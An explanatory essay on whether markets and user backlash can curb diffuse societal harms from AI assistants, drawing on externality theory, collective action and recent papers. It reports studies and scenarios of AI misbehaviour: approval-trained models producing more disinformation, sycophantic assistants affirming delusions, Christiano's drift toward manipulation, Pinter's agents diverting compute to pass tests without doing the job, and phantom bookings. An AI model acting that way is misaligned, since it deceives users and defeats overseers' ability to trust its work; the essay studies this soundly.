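# Societal harms from AI assistants that individual users have no reason to punish

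## How a product that helps its user can harm everyone else

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write and give advice in conversation. They are built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast quantities of text. People mostly judge an assistant by what it does for them: whether the answer was right, the letter read well or the advice helped. That judgement can miss harm to society. An assistant could serve each of its users well and still leave their society worse off because so many people use it.

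Several harms might arise this way. Writing and ideas might become more alike as millions of people draft with the same few models. Political opinions might also become less varied, or shift overall towards one side if assistants consistently lean that way. Public deliberation might weaken if more citizens settle public questions alone with an assistant instead of weighing reasons with people who disagree with them. Trust in courts, newspapers, universities and other institutions might fall. Shared knowledge might decline if people who get their answers from an assistant stop writing the articles, forum posts and corrections that others rely on.

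Only evidence can show whether any of these harms is happening, and on what scale. Bad products usually lose customers because users turn against them or a competitor offers something better. But if one of these harms is real, both checks might fail, since each user bears almost none of the harm that their own use causes.

### Costs that the price leaves out

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people other than the buyer and seller and the price does not reflect it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used industrial smoke as an example, though he did not use the word "externality". A factory's customers pay for its coal and labour but not for the harm its smoke does to the neighbours, so the goods are cheaper than they would be if the price included that harm, and people buy more of them. This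 can happen even when everyone in the transaction is careful and honest.

Faivre and Cen list possible externalities of AI, from higher electricity bills near data centres to weaker trust in shared information. In the case of trust, AI makes false or unreliable text easy to produce, and users, platforms and public institutions bear the burden of checking it. That burden is diffuse and hard to attribute to any particular output. According to Faivre and Cen, competition does not make prices reflect it either, because nearly all generative AI systems carry the same risk. They spend only a paragraph or so on each of the less tangible externalities. They give good grounds for thinking that lost trust fits the definition of an externality, but say little about how large the loss is.

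The things at risk here are largely public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped to maintain them. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) defines a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. Street lighting and clean air are standard examples. A well-informed public is also a public good, because a citizen who never reads the news still lives under the government that better-informed neighbours help to choose.

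The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways people maintain public goods. They can give something up, as volunteers for military service do, or hold back from something, as people do when they limit pollution. Assistants could affect both. A programmer who gives time to shared knowledge by posting solutions on a public forum may stop posting once an assistant has answered the question in private. A student holds back by writing an essay without an assistant to avoid adding to a pile of similar essays.

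### Why a shared interest is not enough

People often fail to protect one of these goods even when everyone would lose from its decline. This is a collective-action problem, in which each person does best by acting one way, though all would be better off if all acted another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a description of it that the economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1916. When everyone gains a little if all refrain from some act, one person who does it anyway barely harms the community and gains far more than their own share of the damage, and everyone else can reason the same way.

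Olson built a general theory on this, challenging the common assumption that groups pursue their shared interests much as individuals pursue their own. He started with a competitive industry, where all the firms would like a higher price and could get one by jointly producing less. But a single firm that cuts its output just sells less at the same price, so each firm keeps producing and the price falls. Olson argued that members of a large organization are in the same position. One person's dues make no noticeable difference to what the organization achieves, and that person benefits whether or not they pay. He pointed out that even nation states have to tax because voluntary contributions would not support them, despite patriotism, a common culture and the obvious value of law and order.

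In this account, whether members act for their group depends heavily on its size. Two large firms that lobby for a subsidy each get a big share of the result, and each notices if the other stops helping. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) explains that in a group of a million, each member receives one millionth of the benefit of acting for the group, and no member has any reason to react to what another does. Olson thought that such groups act only under compulsion, or when members get a separate private reward for taking part, such as the cheap insurance that comes with a union card. The entry gives consumers as an example, since no major country has most of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for them.

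The theory assumes that people act in their own interest, which is only partly true. Most people have some wish to do their share and to be seen doing it, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that looked after shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses these findings, but it also reports experiments in which the desire for other people's approval had less effect as the group grew. Some people also hold back because they dislike contributing while others free ride. Cooperation is hard for users of an assistant on all these counts, because there are millions of them, they are mostly strangers, and few of them know how much anyone else uses it.

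### Leaving and complaining

Customers can discipline a firm in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Exit means cancelling, switching to a rival or going without. Voice means complaining to the firm or in public. User backlash against technology companies is some mixture of the two.

*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models voice as part of a continuing relationship between firm and customer, and tests the model on tweets to major US airlines. Customers tweeted more when the quality of service got worse. Air travel is a favourable setting for voice, though, because a passenger whose plane is late knows about the delay, knows which airline is responsible and has personally lost time.

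Without those conditions, both responses are much less effective. Exit works against a bad restaurant because the customer who leaves avoids the bad dinner. Someone who gives up an assistant because it makes public debate duller loses all of its help and still lives among people who use it. Complaining runs into Olson's problem, since the person who complains makes the effort while everyone shares any improvement in public debate.

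### Which harms are in question

A harm might get past both checks if it falls mostly on people other than the user, each use adds very little to it, and the user experiences good service throughout.

Each of these conditions helps the harm go unchecked. If the harm fell mainly on the user, self-interest would be enough to limit it. If a single use did visible damage, the victims could identify who caused it and object or sue. If the service were poor, people would leave for their own reasons, and the social harm would shrink with the number of users.

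There is some reason to expect assistants to meet the last condition. Developers commonly ask people to compare candidate answers, then train the model to produce more like the preferred ones. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process, together with commercial measures of engagement and satisfaction, tunes assistants to the person in the conversation, while effects on other people and on shared facts stay mostly invisible. This position paper explains how harm to third parties could persist unnoticed, but it does not measure any such harm.

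Many complaints about assistants fall outside these conditions, the simplest being a wrong answer. A cook who follows a bad recipe gets a bad dinner, and next time checks the answer or tries another product. Some errors escape notice, but a user who catches one has an immediate personal reason to act on it.

Users have a much stronger reason to punish an assistant that injures them. Anderson and colleagues recount press reports of people who became delusional over days or weeks of conversation with an assistant that kept affirming what they said, some of whom were eventually hospitalized against their will. Such cases are terrible, but the victims are identifiable, and their families have strong reasons to complain, campaign or sue.

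Harms that users discover later are closer to the border between harms they have reason to punish and harms they don't. A student may rely on an assistant all year, enjoy it, and find out in the exam that they have learned very little. Flattering advice (sycophancy) can work the same way, pleasing users when they get it and leaving them with regrets afterwards. Until then, users have no reason to leave. But they eventually bear the loss themselves, so once they connect it to the assistant, they have as good a reason to quit as the cook did.

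A single product feature can cause both private and social harm. An invented fact misleads the user who asked the question, and may also end up on a web page where it misleads others. Users who punish the product for the private harm will also reduce the social harm, without intending to. Whether markets can limit social harm depends a good deal on how often this happens.

### An invented example with a million users

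This example uses made-up figures. In a society of a million people, each person gains 10 units of benefit a year from using an assistant. Each person's use also does 0.00002 units of harm a year to each of the million people, including the user.

The total harm from one person's use is then a million times 0.00002, which is 20. If everyone uses the assistant, each person gains 10 and bears 20 of accumulated harm, so each ends up 10 worse off than if nobody used it. A person who sees this and quits loses the 10 and avoids only the 0.00002 of harm that their own use did to them, so they end up 9.99998 a year worse off. The other 999,999 people carry on, and the quitter still bears the harm from all of them.

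Now make the harm ten times smaller and leave everything else alone.

| | Harm as first given | Harm ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one person's use to each of the million | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| Cost of one person's use to society | 20 | 2 |
| Each person's position if everyone uses the assistant, compared with nobody using it | 10 worse off | 8 better off |
| Loss to a person who quits alone | 9.99998 | 9.999998 |

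With the smaller harm, the assistant is good on balance. A version without the externality would be better still, but a society would be wrong to give up the assistant to avoid the harm. The bottom row hardly changes, so a self-interested person has practically the same reason to keep using the assistant in both cases. Somebody therefore has to measure the harm, because neither the number of users nor their satisfaction can show which case a society is in.

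In general, suppose each user gains *b* from the assistant, and one person's use harms each of the *N* members of society by *c*. Using the assistant benefits the individual whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but everyone would be better off without it whenever *N* times *c* is greater than *b*. Both hold when *c* is between *b*/*N* and *b*, or from 0.00001 to 10 in this example. This range is very wide and gets wider as the population grows. If *c* is below *b*/*N*, people would be right to put up with the harm if the only alternative were to do without the product.

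With the same figures, exit and voice would both be weak. Suppose a rival assistant does no social harm but is slightly less convenient, by 0.01 a year. A self-interested user would not switch, because switching would reduce the harm they suffer by only 0.00002 a year. Now suppose one person could force the provider to remove the harm by running a campaign that would take effort worth 1,000. Success would be worth 20 million a year to society but only 20 a year to the campaigner, who would need fifty years to break even.

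Real people might quit out of concern for others. Someone who gave strangers' losses even a little over half the weight of their own would quit, because the loss of 20 would outweigh their gain of 10. But they would have to know that the harm exists and roughly how big it is. In the case with the smaller harm, the same concern would lead them to keep using the product.

The example is also simplified in two ways. First, every user adds the same amount of harm, but in reality the first few thousand users of an assistant may not affect the variety of a country's writing. Second, each user's gain is fixed at 10, but part of that gain may come at other people's expense, as when a polished application letter moves one candidate ahead of another. That part disappears once everyone has the same help. People may then keep buying a product they would prefer nobody had, which is known as a product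 market trap.

Perhaps the most important simplification is the assumption that the people who use the assistant also bear the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that with climate change, the harm from what older, richer people consume today falls mainly on the young and the future poor, so each generation can pass on the burden without being worse off itself. Depleted knowledge could work the same way. If the loss falls mainly on people who are now children, today's adult users do not lose from the assistant even when all of them use it, and an agreement among themselves to stop would leave them all worse off.

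## The case that user backlash and markets cannot reach such harms

In the example of a million users, nobody gained by quitting, whether the harm was large or small. Pessimists about markets add a claim about the companies that build assistants. Their full argument has five steps:

1. Widespread use of AI assistants damages something that everyone shares, such as the variety of public opinion or the stock of common knowledge.
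2. No user can detect their own share of the damage.
3. A user who did detect it would gain almost nothing by leaving.
4. Providers improve what users rate highly, pay for and return to.
5. So the damage persists while users become more satisfied.

If this is right, a company and its customers could both be pleased with an assistant's progress for years while the damage went on.

### Which steps need evidence

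The argument depends most on its first step, which is purely a factual claim. Establishing it requires comparing what people wrote, believed or contributed before and after they started using assistants, because reasoning about incentives cannot show whether it is true.

AI assistants could cause such harms even while giving every user good help. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a hypothetical public consultation with strict identity checks, so that fake comments are rare. Officials often take a fluent, well-organized comment as a rough sign that its writer knows and cares about the issue. Once nearly everyone drafts with an assistant, fluency no longer indicates either. Officials can then misjudge what the public wants, even though every comment is genuine. The draft offers this as an illustration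 and does not measure how often it happens.

As the example of a million users showed, it takes little more than arithmetic to see that a user who acts only for their own benefit gains almost nothing by leaving.

Giving up an AI assistant may also become harder as other people's use grows. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of reliance on AI, treats society's ability to check AI output as a public good that depends on people practising their own skills. In the model, a person who hands work to AI takes into account the future value of their skill to themselves, μ<sub>D</sub>. Their skill has a higher value to society, μ<sub>P</sub>, because skilled people also catch errors and train the next generation. The externality is μ<sub>P</sub> − μ<sub>D</sub> for each unit of practice the person skips. Wider use of AI also raises the average output against which everyone is judged, so anyone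 who holds back falls behind. Everyone in the model would prefer less AI use overall, but each person still has a reason to use a lot of it.

Whether users can detect their own share of the damage depends partly on its size, and nobody could notice a change of one part in a million. But people might notice the total. Someone who reads the letters page of a local newspaper every week may see that the letters have started to sound alike, without knowing how much their own letter contributed. That is enough to prompt a complaint, though probably not one directed at the right cause.

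The step about providers is a claim about how companies work, and there is some evidence on it. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that the features that harm society are different from the ones users already punish for their own reasons, such as invented facts. Pessimists often leave this assumption unstated.

### How user approval selects answers

After training an assistant on people's choices between answers, developers keep using approval to improve it. A company can show two versions of a product to different groups of users and keep whichever gets the better figures. The usual figures, according to Anderson and colleagues, include clicks, conversation length, and the Net Promoter Score, a survey measure of how willing customers are to recommend a product. Retention targets and usage-based charges give companies further reason to raise these figures. Anderson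 and colleagues say companies check for effects such as polarization or fragmented knowledge only afterwards, if at all.

This process is good at removing faults that users penalize. If an assistant writes code that crashes, its ratings fall, and the next round of training makes such code rarer. A fault that doesn't affect ratings isn't corrected this way, so it stays as common as the training data made it. If a socially harmful feature raises ratings even slightly, the process will reinforce it.

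Suppose a resident asks an assistant for help with a comment to the town council about a planned bypass, and the model can produce two drafts. Both make the same points, equally accurately and at the same length. Draft A uses the polished phrasing that the model gives everyone, while draft B keeps more of the resident's own wording. These figures are invented:

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
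| Share of raters who prefer it | 52% | 48% |
| Cost to society, from making the council's comments more alike | 3 | 0 |

If the developer follows the majority of 1,001 independent raters, draft A wins about 90% of the time. With 10,001 raters, it wins practically every time. The developer therefore adopts the more harmful style because of a preference that few raters feel strongly about, and more careful testing makes this outcome more certain.

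This calculation does not include the harm to society, so the same draft would win if that harm were 300 instead of 3. But if 52% of raters had preferred draft B, the procedure would have picked the harmless draft just as reliably.

Even a company that wanted to correct the mistake later would find it difficult. Anderson and colleagues point out that companies rarely learn whether a conversation eventually helped the user, because the result comes late and someone would have to follow up. Training therefore relies on users' immediate reactions, which are plentiful. Effects on society are even harder to trace to an answer, because they may take years to appear, they affect people who were never in the conversation, and they result from millions of answers together.

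El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models on an audience's approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on only the winning versions. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A further model checked the results for deception and other harmful content.

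Qwen's social media posts showed the sharpest change. After the second kind of training, they beat the untrained model's posts about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou had told both models to stay truthful, but harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases they checked, which covered five types of harmful content in each model. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which also became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

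This is decent evidence that selecting for approval can introduce harmful features nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence about assistants. The audience was mostly simulated, although real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. More importantly, the models were writing on behalf of a seller, a candidate or an influencer, who may gain when readers are deceived. An assistant's user is normally the reader, and so has a reason to object to being deceived. Users also don't always reward flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people rated an extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one.

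### The same weakness in court

People who can't rely on the market might turn to the courts, but there too it usually falls to individuals to act. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha analyses this problem and separates three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. A person who faces discrimination because of the system suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of those injuries across the affected group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, including people the system never scans. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

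Smuha gives three reasons why individuals seldom challenge such practices. They often don't know about the harm or can't prove what caused it (the knowledge gap problem). When they do know, their own loss may be too small to justify the cost of a case (the threshold problem). They may also have accepted the practice in return for some personal benefit (the egocentrism problem). A customer deciding whether to leave an assistant is in much the same position. Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late, to build up from many repeated acts, and to involve so many contributors that any of them is hard to hold responsible.

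Her examples are in one respect easier than the case of assistants. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and in each example at least one person is wronged individually and might sue. If an assistant served every user well, there would be no such plaintiff. *Collective Societal Risks*, from the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, describes a similar gap in current EU rules, which it says focus on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals and so leave out the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

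### Whether the user is served or fooled

Other writers reach similar conclusions about markets from quite different assumptions, and people can accept some of these arguments while rejecting others.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, and helps less with goals they can't. For example, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. Companies already use profit as a measure of the value they deliver to consumers, and Christiano expects that with enough optimization, profit would eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. People would notice problems and patch the measures for a while, until the job became too complex for human reasoning. There might never be a moment when everyone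 agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

A user's rating of an answer is a quick measure of this kind. In Christiano's story, the measure eventually fails the customer, who ends up manipulated. The five-step argument applies even when users know everything about the product and are right that it helps them, because they could still damage something they share.

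Christiano's scenario also depends on AI far more powerful than the assistants of 2019, and on a failure to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. Christiano commented under his post that his median expectation was that people would solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks. Shulman's reply is a reasonable answer to a worry about losing control, but it is less convincing about diffuse harms, where people may be able to fix the problem without any of them gaining enough to do it.

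In another scenario, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over society step by step, without any sudden takeover by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to keep running. Both reasons weaken as AI replaces people in more roles.

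Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture comes closest to the argument about assistants. Ideas and customs spread when they appeal to individuals, whether or not they do any good. Historically, competition between groups also limited harmful customs, because communities that adopted ruinous ones tended to lose out to others. Kulveit and colleagues call this protection imperfect. User ratings measure an assistant's appeal to individuals quickly and precisely, but there is no equally fast check on its effects on the group. If most countries use the same few assistants, there may be no unaffected community to compare with.

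Kulveit and colleagues, though, take a more optimistic view of today's markets than the one the five-step argument implies. They count consumer choice among the forces that have kept the economy fairly well in line with what people want, and they worry about what happens when people no longer earn the money to exercise it. They mention externalities only in passing, as one way real markets depart from the ideal. The five-step argument, by contrast, applies even when customers have plenty of money and a free choice of products.

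Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people have responded to earlier technologies by interpreting what was happening to them, organizing and fighting back, sometimes long before the facts were clear.

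This objection is a real problem for the five-step argument as well, because its second and third steps describe customers who decide alone. A political movement can rely on a common belief that assistants are bad for society, even if its members can't detect their own share of the harm. The objection therefore counts more against the claim about backlash than against the claim about competition between products. Still, Jedlička's historical comparisons show only that opposition can arise, and a movement based on belief could just as easily attack a harmless product as a harmful one.

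Recent papers also disagree about what to blame. Anderson and colleagues blame the goals that companies train for. They ask providers to offer at least one optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being, with added limits on harm to other people and to shared knowledge. Users might well turn on a mode that improves their own lives, but they have much less reason to turn on the parts that protect everyone else. Faivre and Cen blame prices, so they consider taxes.

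Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, look instead at how separate systems interact. In one of their imagined scenes, three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Each system does its job, but the evening ends with empty tables, surge prices and hundreds of people unable to dine. These diners would notice the harm within hours, unlike people whose public debate slowly grows duller. But noticing it would not be enough to stop it, because a diner who switched to an honest reservation system would probably just lose the table.

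### What follows if nothing corrects the harm

The argument can show at most that nothing in the market would reduce a diffuse harm. It can't show that such a harm exists, that it is large, or that assistants do more social harm than good. The last three premises are equally true of diffuse benefits. Suppose assistants make their users slightly better-informed voters. Each user's neighbours gain a little, but no user can detect their own contribution and nobody would choose an assistant for that reason, so companies would have too little reason to provide the benefit.

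A formal model of a different problem shows how hard it is to infer from a missing incentive whether markets will restrain a harm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners never authorized, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. Prices restrain this to some extent. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable at the margin. Because the agents put some value on profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

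Diversion also raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm at once. That probability, *q*, depends on total diversion in the economy, and each investor treats it as fixed because one firm barely affects it. Prices therefore discourage behaviour that reduces a firm's own profits, but investors ignore their own contribution to the common risk.

In Pinter's one-sector model, under certain conditions, firms install too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. With two sectors, the result can reverse. In one numerical example, extra capacity in the first sector makes the second sector's product scarcer and more valuable, so the second sector's agents return to useful work and total diversion falls. Investors ignore the common risk in both versions, but in this example cutting the first sector's capacity would do harm.

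## The case that markets already keep assistants good for society

Optimists about markets agree with pessimists that companies give customers what they want, but think this mostly benefits society. Customers want correct answers, and people who get them also become better-informed voters and jurors. Optimists think AI assistants produce a large beneficial externality this way, much as people who get vaccinated for their own sake also protect those around them.

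If they are right, it matters less that users can't detect their own effect on society. Private and public interests would largely coincide, so a company seeking revenue would also produce something useful to society. This challenges the pessimists' assumption that users don't already punish features that harm society.

### From social media back to experts

The philosopher Dan Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argued that social media matters mainly because it removed the editors and other gatekeepers who used to decide what the public heard. Opinions that many people already held became visible and normal. In a March 2026 essay, Williams argues that large language models have the opposite effect. Williams calls them "a technocratising force" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*), meaning that they return influence to expert opinion.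 Williams also expects assistants to be more persuasive than human experts, because they can address a parent's specific worries about a vaccine, answer any number of follow-up questions and stay polite.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, reaches a similar view by sorting communication technologies into two groups. Some make people's pictures of reality diverge. The printing press did this by letting readers compare texts and see the contradictions, and social media does it by giving each person a different feed. Others make those pictures converge, as American network television did in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts. Matthews thinks assistants belong with network television because they behave in basically the same way for everyone until a user gives them context, and few people customize them much.

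Both writers have in mind exchanges like one on the social network X about Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent shot dead in Minneapolis. Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that Good had tried to run people over. Someone asked Grok, the assistant built by Musk's company, whether the video supported this, and Grok contradicted Musk. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) notes that other assistants and mainstream news organizations reached the same conclusion as Grok.

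A study by Renault and colleagues offers more evidence than a single exchange can. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives its figures in an essay that Asia Times republished. The study covered about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok or a rival assistant, Perplexity, in 2025. On posts that both assistants rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. This is some way from a single shared picture of reality, although people may mostly request checks on claims that are hard to settle. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time.

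### Who pays for correct answers

Social media companies earn money by selling their users' attention to advertisers. As Vox explains, a false story costs them nothing, and a video about the flat Earth earns them more than an astronomy lecture if it holds more viewers. AI companies mainly sell the ability to do useful work. A law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong, and banks and consultancies also want accurate work. To keep these customers, AI companies have to build models that can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and weigh evidence.

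The optimists' argument then depends on everyone else getting the accuracy that businesses pay for. Vox accepts that a company could in principle build models that are rigorous when used for work but comforting when used at home. But it argues that in practice, adding a little political bias or irrationality tends to spoil a model's commercial usefulness. It cites a change to Grok in July 2025, after which the assistant began calling itself "MechaHitler".

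Williams adds that a company risks damage to its reputation, and possibly a lawsuit, when its product gives people dangerous or plainly false information. Matthews thinks the prospect of huge payouts to people whose delusions an assistant encouraged is already pushing companies to train their models differently, though he isn't sure of this. Under these pressures, companies can benefit the public without intending to. Hvylya, a news site, reports that Williams compares assistants to the bureaus of experts that the writer Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, except that companies are now building them for profit.

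These incentives are strong when someone discovers the error. A lawyer who cites a case the assistant invented will probably hear about it from the other side or the judge, and the firm can quickly complain or switch providers. The public benefits too, because training a model not to invent cases for lawyers probably makes it invent fewer facts for everyone.

Markets are much weaker on questions with no correct answer. Suppose a resident asks an assistant whether the town should build the planned bypass. Even if every fact in the reply is true, the assistant has to put some considerations first and leave others out, and no test can show whether traffic noise should come before farmland. If thousands of residents get the same three considerations in the same order, the council may hear little else. Yet nobody received a wrong answer, and a law firm trying out the model would find nothing to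 complain about. Liability doesn't help either because, as Smuha's analysis of societal harm suggests, there may be no individual with a loss worth suing over.

The "MechaHitler" episode is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that a crude change can publicly wreck a model. A slight, consistent bias on taxes or immigration would be much harder to see, and the company might not lose a single business customer over it.

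The contrast with social media also depends on who pays, and that is changing. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that assistants from Microsoft, Google and Amazon already carry advertisements, and that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT. *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* predicts that assistants funded this way will face the same market pressures as social platforms. Vox raises a similar concern about any company that loses the competition for business customers and tries to hold people's attention instead.

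Renault and colleagues' study hints that the paying customer matters. The version of Grok that developers use through a programming interface agreed with human fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, and more often than the version that answers the public on X. The optimists' theory predicts this difference, but the sample was small, and the two versions may differ for reasons unrelated to who pays.

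### Paying to stand out

Answers can be correct and still be too uniform. Optimists reply that customers who sell what the assistant helps them make have a private reason to want variety. An advertising agency or a novelist, for example, loses business by sounding like everyone else.

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models this idea mathematically. Several producers use AI tools to make content for the same market. A producer earns the full value of content type *k*, *d*<sub>k</sub>, if nobody else makes that type. If *C* producers make it, each earns *d*<sub>k</sub>/*C*<sup>γ</sup>, where a larger γ means a larger penalty for making the same type as others.

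Raghavan makes two main assumptions about the tools. First, each tool ranks its outputs from most to least likely, and rewording a request never changes the ranking. Everyone who uses a tool is therefore drawn towards the same outputs, which creates the uniformity in the model. Second, users can choose any mix of outputs, from always taking the top one to spreading their choices evenly, as long as they never choose a lower-ranked output more often than a higher-ranked one.

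Raghavan's simplest example has two producers and two types, and γ is 1, so producers of the same type split its value equally. The producers could be publishers, and the types could be detective stories, worth 3, and ghost stories, worth 2. A publisher with no rival would always make detective stories. If both publishers do that, they earn 1.5 each, and readers who want ghost stories get nothing.

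Each publisher can do better by sometimes making a ghost story. If each makes a detective story with probability *p*, a detective story earns 3(1 − *p*/2) on average and a ghost story earns 2(1 − (1 − *p*)/2). These earnings are equal when *p* is 4/5, and neither publisher can then gain by changing its mix. The table shows the total value of the types that at least one publisher makes.

| | Chance that each publisher makes a detective story | Average total value |
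|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 100% | 3.0 |
| Each responds to the other | 80% | 3.6 |
| Best mix for the market, if both use the same one | 60% | 3.8 |

Competition recovers most of the lost variety but does not produce the best mix. When a publisher makes a second detective story, it takes half of the detective-story earnings from its rival, and readers gain nothing new. Each publisher counts this transfer as a gain, so both make too many detective stories.

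Raghavan proves that the same pattern holds generally. Adding competitors or raising the penalty for being alike makes output more varied, but never more varied than would be best for the market. Competition still delivers at least half the value of the best possible outcome.

Raghavan tested whether this holds without the strict assumptions by simulating a word game, Scattergories, with six small language models. Players had to give an answer that fit a category and began with a given letter, and they earned less when others gave the same answer. They could adjust only how random their model's answers were, and generally chose more randomness as the number of players grew. With one player, Llama 3.1 was the best model, giving a valid answer 92% of the time against 68% for Phi-3.5. In larger games where players could choose between the two, most chose Phi-3.5 because it could give a wider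 range of correct answers. A model that scores worse on an ordinary test can therefore win customers by being less predictable.

Real people also respond to an incentive to be original, but only partly. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, paid some participants for originality and others for technical quality, and gave half of each group an assistant. In one trial, 400 people wrote product pitches. Assistant users paid for originality produced more varied work than those paid for technical quality on six of seven measures based on meaning and style. A trial with 200 people writing short stories found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. In both trials, people with an assistant still wrote less varied texts than people without one.

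Participants who were paid for originality also copied less of the assistant's text, and much of the extra variety seems to have come from their own editing. So a market that rewards originality may lead people to rewrite an assistant's text without creating much demand for a less uniform assistant.

Developers don't have to end up with interchangeable products. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyzes companies that compete for rank on public comparisons of AI models. In their analysis, companies that turn investment into capabilities in similar ways tend to build similar models, while lasting differences in what each company does well can keep models distinct. Their data show the leading models getting closer in overall performance while developers keep advantages in particular categories, such as coding or mathematics. But two assistants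 with different strengths in these areas could still give the same account of the bypass.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) goes further in theory. In its model, providers' aims differ from their users' aims and from one another's. If the providers' aims are varied enough, and they can tailor an assistant to each user, competition gives every user the benefits of an assistant that fully shares that user's goals. This result doesn't cover effects on anyone other than users. It is also in tension with Matthews's argument, which relies on assistants behaving in much the same way for everybody.

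### When being alike costs nothing

Raghavan's result doesn't hold when producers lose nothing by being alike. The paper gives the example of teachers who use AI to write problem sets. A homework question is just as useful when a teacher in another town has set the same one, so competition doesn't make the questions more varied. That changes only if solutions start to circulate online and students can copy them.

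Much of public life resembles the teachers' case. A resident whose comment on the bypass matches the neighbours' comments loses no income, and may benefit if officials count how many people made each point. People forming an opinion at home have no competitors. In the model, γ is zero in such cases, and everyone takes the output they value most.

The limit on the loss also covers only value within the market. Raghavan points out that AI developers benefit from the variety of the public writing they train on, yet the writers receive none of that benefit and have no reason to consider it. If enough value of this kind lies outside the market, writing could become far more uniform than is best for society.

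Markets therefore protect fairly well the accuracy of facts that customers check, and the variety of work where sameness loses sales. Neither pressure does much to protect the mix of considerations people hear about a public question, or the variety of views they end up with.

### Whether agreement is good

Williams and Matthews think a move towards agreement would mostly be an improvement on social media, but both see some danger in it. Hvylya reports that Williams calls the argument "highly speculative", bases it largely on personal use of the models, and accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that a loss of intellectual diversity could be dangerous. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch has since tested the idea on chatbots. Network news gave the United States a shared picture, but it was narrow and slanted. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith in 1961 for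 "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the American South.

Optimists also disagree about what people would converge on. Williams expects expert opinion to gain influence. Noah Smith expects assistants to pull people towards the middle of the country's opinions, because the text used to train assistants comes from people on all sides. If most economists oppose a rent freeze that most voters want, an assistant can't move people towards both the economists' view and the majority's. Smith welcomes a push towards consensus after years of social media, but adds that getting everyone to agree is different from getting them to believe the right thing.

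Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers can measure how much assistants change people's beliefs and whether the new beliefs are more accurate. The effect may be small either way, since *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion are hard to bring about at scale. Another factual question is whether a society with fewer dissenters takes longer to discover its experts' mistakes.

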